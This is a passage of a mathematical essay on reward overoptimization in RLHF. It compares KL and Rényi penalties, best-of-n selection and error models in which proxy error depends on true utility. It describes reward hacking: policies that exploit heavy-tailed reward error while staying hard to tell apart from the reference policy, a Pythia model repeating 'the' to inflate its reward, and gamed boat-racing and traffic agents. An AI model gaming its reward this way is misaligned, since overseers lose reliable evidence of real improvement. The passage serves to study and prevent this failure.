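Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers. Theorem 3 in Kwa and colleagues shows that a language model's policy can achieve the same result by choosing one token at a time. The theorem requires that each choice of token leads to exactly one next state and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both conditions hold in ordinary RLHF, where the state is the text so far.

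The construction first reweights complete responses by a factor that depends only on whether they score above $t$. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of responses equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. The policy then gives each next token its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities over a response is the response's reweighted probability. The divergence over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the average per token is no larger.

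In the row with $t = 10{,}000$, each extreme response becomes a billion times as likely. For a 100-token response, this requires multiplying each token's probability by an average factor of only 1.23. The policy matches the reference policy on 999 responses out of 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post that preceded the paper, points out that the policy would be hard to distinguish from the reference policy by its outputs alone. The rare failures resemble those of a model that waits for an opportunity to misbehave, but they can occur without any such intention.

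### What the theorems say about true utility

Theorem 2 is the light-tailed result mentioned earlier. It shows that a limit on the divergence limits the mean, and that the largest possible rise in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. To prove the second part for a $V$ with mean zero, we substitute $V$ for $X$ in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and divide by $\lambda$. This bounds the rise by the divergence divided by $\lambda$, plus $\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda V}]$. The second term goes to zero with $\lambda$, so choosing a small enough $\lambda$ and then a small enough divergence keeps the rise below any positive target.

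Corollary 1 combines the theorems. If true utility is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero while their expected proxy score grows without limit. Their expected true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. The corollary does not require $V$ and $X$ to be independent. In the example with $t = 10{,}000$, if $V$ is standard normal, its expected value can rise by at most 0.2, while the expected proxy score rises by 15.

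The policy stays near the reference, which keeps true utility near its starting level whatever the error distribution. The corollary therefore does not show that heavy-tailed error makes outcomes worse. Heavy-tailed error removes the incentive to move the policy further from the reference and makes a rising proxy score useless as evidence of improvement.

True utility can also be much lower, because the definition of a light tail restricts only large positive values of $V$. If the reference policy has a heavy-tailed risk of disasters, Theorem 1 applies to $-V$, and some policies with almost no divergence from the reference policy have extremely low true utility. If the upper tail of $V$ is heavy as well, a small divergence does not limit expected $V$ in either direction.

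### Whether training finds these policies

Such policies exist, but a training run may not produce one. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective has no maximum, so training cannot converge to an optimum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the low-divergence policies are only one of many high-scoring families and that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which might allow true utility to grow too.

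A commenter on the blog post objected that training would probably have to sample some extreme responses to learn such a policy, and that their enormous scores would make them easy to catch. The authors agreed that this was fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in their claim about detection. They still worried about future training methods that generalize better to situations never sampled, or that reinforce behavior internally, where nobody can see the rewards.

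The main example supports the commenter's point, at least for isolated errors. Extreme responses have a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy, so a run that drew ten million responses from that policy would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. But the policy changes as it trains. If moderately overrated responses resemble extremely overrated ones, training can reach the extremes gradually.

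Kwa and colleagues showed this in an experiment that trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model's score stood in for $V$, and they added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted itself toward a target of 0.5, and responses could be up to 256 tokens long. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its responses used "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed $10^9$.

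The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a heavy-tailed error when there is a smooth path to it. It gives little evidence of how often learned rewards contain such a path, because the researchers built this one. They add that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

### Objectives that make the failure more likely

A fixed limit on the divergence, or a penalty that adjusts toward a target, makes the failure more likely. By Theorem 2, a finite divergence already limits how far a light-tailed $V$ can rise. Kwa and colleagues argue that $V$ will probably end up near its starting level. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, the frequency of hacked responses, and the severity of the hacks. Once hacks are severe, giving up quality to make them more severe reduces the expected score only a little,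 whereas giving up frequency reduces it a lot.

A calculation makes this concrete. Let $V$ be standard normal and the error an independent Pareto variable with tail $x^{-3}$, and limit the divergence to 0.5 nats. The policy can spend this budget on shifting $V$ upward or on raising the probability of errors above some threshold. These are the best splits for the proxy score:

| Errors made more likely | Share of responses with such an error | Rise in expected $U$ | Rise in expected $V$ |
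|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Above 10 | 11% | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| Above 100 | 5% | 7.6 | 0.07 |
| Above 10,000 | 2.2% | 329 | 0.002 |

As hacks become more severe, their frequency falls by a factor of about five and the gain in true utility almost disappears. The proxy score rises with each row down the table, so an optimizer that can find more severe hacks is rewarded for using them.

The argument is even stronger for an objective of the form $\sigma(\mathbb{E}[U]) - \beta D$, where $\sigma$ levels off at 1. By Theorem 1, some policies bring this objective arbitrarily close to 1. Any policy that brings it within $\delta$ of 1 has a divergence of at most $\delta/\beta$. Every nearly optimal policy is therefore close to the reference, so $\mathbb{E}[V]$ barely increases if $V$ is light-tailed.

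Many developers now train without a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two 2025 projects that improved the reasoning of language models this way, one of them with rewards computed by rules. It describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" because the penalty limits how far the policy can move but leaves the proxy's errors in place. Dropping the penalty does not solve heavy-tailed error, but a reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no heavy tail for the policy to exploit.

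### Bounding the reward

Clipping replaces every score above a limit with that limit. If developers clip the Pareto score at 100, a policy that makes responses at the limit more likely gains only about 0.3 points at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, compared with 15 points for the unclipped score. It can still gain about 10 points at 1.06 nats, so a limit far above ordinary scores helps only if the divergence is small.

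As with the stock-trading agent, clipping does the most harm when true utility is itself heavy-tailed. If the probability that an investment is worth more than $x$ falls as $x^{-1.5}$, investments worth more than 100 are worth 300 on average, but a reward clipped at 100 gives them all the same score. The clipped proxy therefore underrates the best investments by a heavy-tailed amount.

Clipping too low can also do harm when scores are light-tailed. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), attributes overoptimization mainly to reward models that can't distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. A limit within the range of good responses' scores would create the same problem by giving every response above it the same score.

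### Rényi penalties

Another remedy is to charge more for large changes in probability. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ goes to 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. At order 2, limiting it is equivalent to limiting the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a rare response a billion times more likely adds only 20.7 to the logarithm for that response. The Rényi divergence instead averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm. The policy with $t = 10{,}000$ has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 13.8 nats.

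Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the proxy score. Their Theorem 5.2 assumes a sub-Weibull score, with $K$ large enough that $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(|U - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]|^\theta / K^\theta)] \le 2$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \le K\left(2^{1/\theta}\left[D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + b\right]^{1/\theta} + 2\right),$$

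where $b$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. At any fixed budget, the expected score is therefore finite, even for $\theta < 1$, where KL gives no such limit.

The bound is too loose to use as an estimate. With $\theta = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 2$, the paper's conditions make $b$ about 9.1. The right-hand side is then about $335K$ even for the reference policy, whose gain is zero.

The theorem also excludes power-law and lognormal scores, but Hölder's inequality covers many of these cases. Under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, it gives a finite bound on the mean score whenever the score has a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$. If $\alpha$ is too close to 1 for the score's tail, that moment is infinite and the limit gives no protection. Lognormal scores meet the condition for every $\alpha$ above 1, while scores with the tail $x^{-3}$ need $\alpha$ above 1.5. For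 that tail, a limit of 0.02 nats at $\alpha = 2$ lets the mean rise by at most 0.12, compared with 15 or more under the same limit on KL.

### A limited proxy score does not ensure better outcomes

These results limit how high the proxy score can go. Whether true utility improves is a separate question, and the answer depends on which responses the optimizer favors. Zhang and colleagues show that, under a limit on the Rényi divergence, the optimal policy normally multiplies each response's reference probability by a number proportional to

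$$\left(U - \tau\right)_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)},$$

where the subscript plus means that negative values become zero. The cutoff $\tau$ rises with the budget. At order 2, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas a KL penalty gives exponential weights.

We can apply this to the earlier example in which $V$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the error has the tail $x^{-3}$. The optimal policies at order 2 give these values:

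| Rényi budget (nats) | Expected $U$ | Expected $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 1.38 | 3.7 | 0.82 |
| 3.93 | 7.6 | 0.69 |
| 8.13 | 28.9 | 0.55 |
| 15.2 | 299 | 0.51 |

Under a Rényi penalty, optimizing with a small budget raises true utility. As the budget grows and the cutoff rises past all ordinary scores, the optimizer again selects mainly for error, and true utility returns to its starting level. A Rényi penalty therefore delays this failure until the budget is large enough, whereas a KL penalty permits it at any budget.

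With a heavy-tailed error, a KL penalty on the states an agent visits has the same weakness as one on its actions. Another commenter on the blog post mentioned a proposal to penalize changes in states instead of changes in actions. This does address a real problem, since a car that turns sharply slightly more often may end up off a cliff.

### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model for the proxy score and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter one, never used in training, as a stand-in for true utility. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts. They fixed the penalty strength $\beta$ at 1 and varied the order from 1, which gives the KL penalty, to 10.

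The original scores looked light-tailed, so the researchers made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but with the power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

With the transformed scores and a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then leveled off. The result fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tail. The transformation also makes large scores much larger relative to a fixed penalty. Since the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, raising the order at the same $\beta$ strengthens the penalty as well as changing its form. A comparison with KL at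 higher values of $\beta$ would help separate these effects.

To show how much heavier the transformation had made the tails, they computed the sample average of $e^{sU}$ before and after it. At $s = -0.4$ under KL with the power 8, the average rose from 1.80 to 5.77 million. Because $s$ is negative, this increase reflects very low scores and provides little evidence about the overrated responses that matter for the theorem.

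In a second experiment, they added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores. The stronger model's score again rose and leveled off, but they list only orders from 2 to 10, so the experiment offers no direct comparison with KL. The noise also had mean zero for every response, so no response had an inflated expected score for the policy to exploit. The experiment therefore tests whether training can cope with noisy rewards more than with misspecified ones.

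### Why best-of-$n$ behaves differently

Under best-of-$n$, no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before. The policy with $t = 10{,}000$ multiplies some probabilities by a billion, so best-of-$n$ would need at least a billion samples to match it. The same cap keeps the Rényi divergence of best-of-$n$ at or below $\ln n$ at every order, so it stays within a Rényi budget of $\ln n$ without any penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests directly limiting the ratio of new to old probabilities as a remedy.

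With a sub-Weibull score, the expected maximum grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. The rough count used earlier for normal scores gives this rate, because $n e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$ equals 1 when $x = K(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. For the tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, where $\theta = 1/2$, the expected maximum is 29 for $n = 100$, 97 for $n = 10{,}000$ and 209 for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. With a power-law tail, the expected maximum grows faster, in proportion to $n^{1/3}$ for the tail $x^{-3}$, but is still finite for every $n$.

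Unlike best-of-$n$, a KL-penalized policy can search extremely hard on rare occasions. Zhang and colleagues construct a selection rule that takes the maximum of $n$ values with a probability proportional to $1/\ln n$ and otherwise picks at random. A policy can similarly imitate best-of-$n$ with probability $1/\ln n$ and the reference policy otherwise, and its KL divergence then stays below 1 nat for every $n$. With the tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, its expected score rises by 15 when $n$ is a million and by 29 when $n$ is a trillion, and the increase has no upper limit as $n$ grows.

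Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-$n$ avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when scores are sub-Weibull. This is correct for the proxy score, but if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of a bounded $V$, the expected true utility of the selected sample still typically returns to its starting level as $n$ grows. The slower growth of the score therefore mainly gives developers more room to stop increasing $n$ before that happens.

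Hsu and colleagues try to choose the right amount of caution for each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates the shape of the upper tail of the proxy scores and selects a response using weights between the exponential weights of a KL penalty and the linear weights of a chi-squared penalty. It outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But it measures the distribution of $U$, which can look the same whether the high-scoring responses are excellent or the reward model is overrating them.

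## Error that depends on true utility

Every result so far in which stronger optimization keeps raising true utility assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent. Without independence, optimizing a proxy can stop raising true utility or lower it, even if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of $V$.

### The objection to independence

If the error is independent of true utility, the proxy is as likely to overrate a bad option by 10 points as a good one. That seems implausible, because people choose proxies that work in familiar situations, and these tend to fail in particular unfamiliar ones. Counting smiles is a fair measure of happiness among people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. An expert's rating tracks the quality of research proposals until someone writes a proposal designed to manipulate the expert. In both cases, the proxy makes its largest errors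 on bad options. Scarcity can have a similar effect if raising the proxy score uses up resources needed to increase true utility.

When readers raised this objection, the researchers who proved the theorems for independent error defended independence as a toy model. Some features of a research plan raise its rating because they make it better, such as a solution to a real problem. Others, such as an optimistic tone, raise the rating without affecting quality. If the two kinds of features vary separately, $V$ and $X$ are roughly independent. The researchers also wanted to show that optimization can fail even when error and utility don't conflict, because earlier work had covered cases where they do.

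This argument supports the negative results better than the positive ones. It is useful to know that heavy-tailed error can prevent optimization from increasing true utility even when the error has no unfavorable dependence on that utility. But a theorem that light-tailed error is harmless is of little use if real errors violate its main assumption, that error is independent of true utility.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that error depends on true utility in real reward models. The models they tested appeared light-tailed, and they take their Theorem 4 to imply that light-tailed, independent error prevents overoptimization. But Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, so Kwa and colleagues infer that policies with high error probably also activate features that people dislike. They also mention other explanations, such as heavy tails that their search missed. They suggest looking for reward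 models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences.

The inference has another gap, because independent, light-tailed error can also make expected $V$ fall as the score rises. Gui and colleagues prove that independent error is guaranteed not to cause such a fall, whatever the distribution of $V$, if and only if the error's density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward.

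Suppose $V$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an option is good if $V = 1$. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, centered on 0 for 99% of options and on 5 for the other 1%, regardless of $V$. This error is light-tailed but not log-concave. Among options scoring above 1, 94% are good. Above 3, nearly all the options come from the overrated 1%, and only 50% are good. Above 7, almost all are good again, but only about one option in 9,000 scores that high. Because the error is independent of $V$, the share of good options above any threshold never falls below one half.

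### Unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough

A natural weaker assumption is that the error averages zero and is light-tailed at every value of $V$. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which $V$ is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

Expected $V$ goes to 1 as the threshold rises, although they state that it goes to 0. The counterexample still works, because expected $V$ would grow without limit if the error had the same variance everywhere.

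An option outside the middle range passes a high threshold $t$ only if $V$ exceeds $t$, which happens with probability roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. An option in the middle range can pass because of error, with probability roughly $e^{-t^2/8}$. At high thresholds, almost all the options that pass therefore come from the middle range. Within that range, a higher $V$ still makes passing more likely, so the average $V$ of the options that pass slowly approaches 1, the top of the range, as $t$ rises.

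| Threshold | Share of options kept | Expected $V$ | Expected $V$ if the error had variance 4 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.57 | 2.09 |

At a threshold of 4, removing the error from the best and worst options cuts expected $V$ by two thirds. When the error distribution is the same for all options, some excellent options are overrated too. Without that error, they are selected less often relative to overrated mediocre ones. Improving a proxy's accuracy only on the best options can therefore make the selected options worse.

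### Correlated normal error

If $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal but correlated, one formula still describes the result. Let $a$ be the variance of $V$, $b$ the variance of $X$ and $c$ their covariance, and let both means be zero. The covariance of $V$ and $U$ is then $a + c$, and the variance of $U$ is $a + b + 2c$. The argument for independent normal error carries over, with

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, u.$$

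Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same slope for high thresholds. With $c = 0$ it is the fraction $k$ from before.

The slope can be negative. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is $-0.5/2 = -0.25$, so each extra point of proxy score lowers expected true utility by a quarter of a point. An option with one more unit of true utility has an error that is 1.5 units lower on average, so it scores half a unit lower on average. Best-of-100 has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected true utility of −0.89.

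The slope is negative whenever $c < -a$. Because $|c|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{ab}$, this requires the error to have a larger variance than true utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume the opposite, $a > b$. Their conclusion that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect in the light-tailed case holds only under that assumption.

This failure is easy to detect. The overall correlation between $U$ and $V$ in the example is −0.35, so a test on a few hundred typical options would show that the proxy tends to fall as true utility rises. When the variables are jointly normal, a proxy that works on typical options also works on extreme ones.

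Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that positive covariance between $V$ and $X$ lowers expected $V$. Under their assumption, this is true at a fixed threshold. But positive covariance also spreads out the scores, so more options pass the same threshold. If the number of options examined is fixed instead, the result can reverse. These values are for $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$:

| Covariance $c$ | Slope | Correlation of $U$ and $V$ | Expected $V$ of best-of-100 |
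|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 2.18 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 2.37 |

Error that grows with true utility exaggerates the scores of good options, which makes the forecast worse but the ranking better.

### A power law made of light-tailed errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example has an error that is largest for the worst options. $V$ is exponential with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. With the scale of the error set to 1, an option of true utility $v$ has an error above $x$ with probability

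$$P(X > x \mid V = v) = e^{-v(x^q - 1)} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1.$$

For $q = 2$ this falls about as fast as a normal tail at any fixed $v$ above zero. The rate of decline is proportional to $v$, however, so options with $V$ near zero can have enormous errors. Averaging over $V$ gives

$$P(X > x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-v}\, e^{-v(x^q - 1)}\, dv = \int_0^\infty e^{-v x^q}\, dv = x^{-q},$$

which is a power law. The error is therefore light-tailed at every value of $V$ that occurs but heavy-tailed overall.

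The last integral also shows that $V$ is exponentially distributed with mean $x^{-q}$ among options with errors above $x$. At a very high threshold $t$, almost every option that passes has an error close to $t$ or higher, so expected $V$ is approximately $t^{-q}$. Expected $V$ therefore approaches zero, the worst possible value, as $t$ rises, whereas an independent error with the same power law would return it to its starting level of 1.

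Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that a larger $q$, which means a lighter overall tail, makes expected $V$ fall faster. Their derivation is correct for a fixed threshold in the limit. But $t^{-q}$ is also approximately the share of options that pass. Two proxies with different values of $q$ therefore give almost the same expected $V$ if both keep the top one in a million. At moderate thresholds, the lighter tail is better:

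| Threshold | Share kept, $q = 2$ | Expected $V$, $q = 2$ | Share kept, $q = 3$ | Expected $V$, $q = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.14 | 0.11% | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.013% | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |

The harm in this example comes from how the error depends on $V$, so the example isn't evidence that lighter tails are more dangerous. The overall tail index mostly determines how high the threshold must be before the harm appears.

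### Noise that varies with true utility

Errors can also be normal with mean zero at every $V$ but have a standard deviation $\sigma(v)$ that varies. The logarithm of the probability density of a score $s$, given $V = v$, is then

$$-\frac{(s - v)^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} - \ln \sigma(v) + \text{constant} = -\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} + \frac{s v}{\sigma(v)^2} + \dots$$

where the omitted terms don't involve $s$. For large $s$, the term in $s^2$ dominates, and it is least negative where $\sigma(v)$ is largest. A very high score is therefore evidence that the option belongs to the noisiest group. The advantage of a higher $v$ only enters through the smaller term in $s$.

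Best-of-$n$ therefore converges on the noisiest options, even if they are the worst available. Gui and colleagues call this effect "scale beats shift". Their proof assumes that $V$ is bounded and that $\sigma(v)$ has a unique maximum.

The simulations covered 12 settings, with $V$ uniformly distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In all six settings where the noise increased with $V$, true utility was highest at $n = 512$, the largest value tried. In four of the six where the noise decreased with $V$, true utility clearly declined after peaking. The largest drop from the peak was 1.94 standard deviations, which left the selected options worse than random ones. In one of the settings with a decline, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a standard accuracy test would have given little warning.

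If the error is proportional to $V$, the noise is largest at whichever end of the range is farther from zero. If that is the low end, best-of-$n$ converges on the worst options. If the range is symmetric around zero, the two ends are equally noisy, and the term in $s$ makes best-of-$n$ converge on the best options. This is probably why the proportional errors in the earlier simulations did no harm.

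### Right and wrong answers as two normal distributions

The same effect appears when an answer is simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. Best-of-$n$ succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both distributions are normal, the means determine whether a second sample helps, and the standard deviations determine what happens as $n$ grows:

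| | Correct answers vary more | Incorrect answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | accuracy rises toward 1 | accuracy rises, then falls toward 0 |
| Correct answers score lower on average | accuracy falls, then rises toward 1 | accuracy falls toward 0 |

For the case in which accuracy rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues estimate when the incorrect answers catch up. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Setting this equal for correct answers (mean $\mu_c$, standard deviation $\sigma_c$) and incorrect ones ($\mu_w$, $\sigma_w$) gives

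$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a gap of 1 between the means, $n^*$ is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. Halving the difference raises the exponent from 2 to 8, so a small error in estimating the standard deviations changes $n^*$ by a large factor.

Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as a rough scale and caution that it is not the best $n$. The difference can be large. Suppose that half of all answers are correct and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Numerical integration gives these approximate values:

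| | $\sigma_w = 1.5$ | $\sigma_w = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n^*$ from the formula | 7 | 3,000 |
| Best $n$ | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy at the best $n$ | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy at $n^*$ | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| $n$ at which accuracy is back to 0.50 | 65 | 60,000 |

In the right-hand column, stopping at $n^*$ would use about 100 times as many samples as the best choice and lose 10 of the 24 percentage points that the best choice gains over a random answer. The formula is useful mainly for showing that the turning point depends on the ratio of the two gaps.

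Since nobody knows which answers are correct when a model is in use, Yano and colleagues propose fitting two normal distributions to the unlabeled scores. They treat the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and stop sampling early if the fit predicts a decline. Because this method assumes that correct answers score higher on average, it cannot detect a reward model that scores incorrect answers higher.

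### Equal means and variances are not enough

Requiring the error to have the same variance at every $V$ would rule out the previous examples of varying noise, but the highest-scoring options could still be mostly bad. Suppose good options have $V = 1$ and a standard normal error, while bad options have $V = 0$ and an error of 100 once in 10,000 times and about −0.01 otherwise. Both errors have mean zero and variance 1, but practically every option that scores above 10 is bad. If the two kinds are equally common, best-of-20,000 selects a bad option at least 63% of the time.

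El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in their Theorem 6 that the harm can be unlimited. They let $-V$ be exponential with mean 1, so $V$ is never positive and can be arbitrarily bad. At each value $v$, the upper part of the error follows a power law with tail index

$$3 + \frac{1}{1 - v}.$$

The index is 4 for the best options and approaches 3 for the worst, so the error has slightly heavier tails for worse options. At each $v$, a chance of a fixed negative error brings the mean error to zero, and the error is scaled to have the same variance everywhere. Expected $V$ still goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

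To see why, we can write $h = -v$ for how bad an option is. Apart from factors that matter less, its chance of passing a threshold $t$ is proportional to $t^{-3} e^{-\ln t/(1+h)}$, which increases with $h$. Very bad options are rare, with density $e^{-h}$. The two effects combine to give the survivors a density roughly proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ln t}{1 + h} - h\right).$$

This is largest at $1 + h = \sqrt{\ln t}$, so the typical survivor has a true utility of about $1 - \sqrt{\ln t}$, which decreases without bound as $t$ grows.

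The decline is very slow. At a threshold a million times the scale of the error, the options that pass cluster near $V = -2.7$, compared with an average of −1 before selection. Fewer than one option in $10^{20}$ passes that threshold. The theorem shows that means and variances cannot rule out unlimited harm, but no realistic search would lower $V$ far in this example. The example with errors of 100 matters more in practice, because a few thousand samples are enough to cause trouble.

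### What a guarantee would need

Selection works on scores, so what matters is the distribution of $V + X$ at each value of $V$. A procedure that gives more weight to higher scores is never worse than a random choice if, for every threshold $t$,

$$P(X > t - v \mid V = v) \text{ does not decrease as } v \text{ increases.}$$

Better options are then at least as likely to pass as worse ones. If the condition fails for some pair of values, selecting from a population that contains only options with those two values will do worse than random selection at some threshold.

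An equivalent condition is that when one group of options is better than another by 1 point, the worse group's error exceeds the better group's by at most 1 point at every percentile. Independent errors always satisfy this. Correlated normal errors satisfy it when $c \ge -a$. In the example, it fails for the top 2.3% of each group when $\sigma_w = 1.5$, but only for about the top one in 32,000 when $\sigma_w = 1.25$.

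A stronger condition is needed to ensure that a higher score always means a higher expected $V$, whatever mix of options the reference distribution contains. For any two values of $V$, the ratio of the score's density under the higher value to its density under the lower value must never decrease as the score rises. For independent errors, this is the log-concavity condition of Gui and colleagues. Normal errors whose variance differs with $V$ always violate the condition at some scores, and these are high scores if options with lower $V$ have noisier scores.

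Selection approaches the best available options only if the chance that a worse option passes also becomes negligible relative to the chance that a better one does. Light-tailed error at each value of $V$ doesn't ensure this, because the condition depends on how the tails at different values of $V$ compare.

A developer who uses best-of-$n$ with a known $n$ doesn't need these conditions to hold for scores much rarer than one in $n$. But checking the percentile condition for best-of-1000 requires several thousand options at each level of true utility, with $V$ known for all of them. An average error rate or a correlation over typical options cannot replace that check.

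## Error with a bounded size

Some error models assume no distribution for $X$ and only limit its size. Their guarantees hold wherever the errors fall, including on the options an optimizer is most likely to choose. Full maximization is safe if the limit applies to every option. If the limit applies only on average over a reference distribution, the guarantee weakens as the optimized policy moves away from that distribution.

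### At most ε everywhere

Suppose that $|X| \le \varepsilon$ for every option. Let $y_U$ be the option with the highest proxy score and $y_V$ the option with the highest true utility. Then

$$V(y_U) \ge U(y_U) - \varepsilon \ge U(y_V) - \varepsilon \ge V(y_V) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $y_U$ has the highest score under $U$. Maximizing $U$ therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true utility. The loss reaches $2\varepsilon$ if the proxy underrates the best option by $\varepsilon$, overrates a worse one by $\varepsilon$, and the resulting tie is broken in favor of the worse option.

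The proof doesn't involve tails, independence or the strength of optimization. Full maximization is also the cautious choice under this model. The worst possible true utility of an option with score $U$ is $U - \varepsilon$, so the option with the highest score has the best worst case.

In a task with many steps, the errors can add up. If each step's reward is off by at most 0.01 and counts 1% less than the previous step's, the weights sum to 100, so a policy's total reward can be off by 1. The total loss can reach 2 because the chosen policy may be overestimated by 1 while the best policy is underestimated by 1.

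The assumption is hard to justify. A developer who checks 10,000 typical outputs and finds no error above $\varepsilon$ can be 95% confident that such errors have a reference probability below about 0.03%. The check puts no limit on how large those errors are, and a maximizer may select the outputs that have them. Ruling them out requires some knowledge of the functions. For example, if $U$ and $V$ are both linear in the same few features, accurate values on a handful of well-chosen options determine both functions everywhere. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a neural network and human preferences.

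*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers the assumption that the error has a bounded size, and rejects it because all the paper's motivating examples violate it. In one, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, which scored well but lost every race. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects the assumption for the same reason. In its traffic simulator, a policy rewarded for average vehicle speed learned to block highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely but the blocked cars' commutes became arbitrarily long.

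### Small on average

Developers can more plausibly establish that the error is small on average over the reference distribution. Let

$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X^2]}$$

be the root-mean-square error. To find the average error of another policy $\pi$, we can reweight the reference distribution and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} X\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^2\right]}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X^2]} = \varepsilon_2 \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

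The last step uses the definition of the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0)^2] - 1$. The bound requires only that $\pi$ never choose an option that has zero probability under the reference policy.

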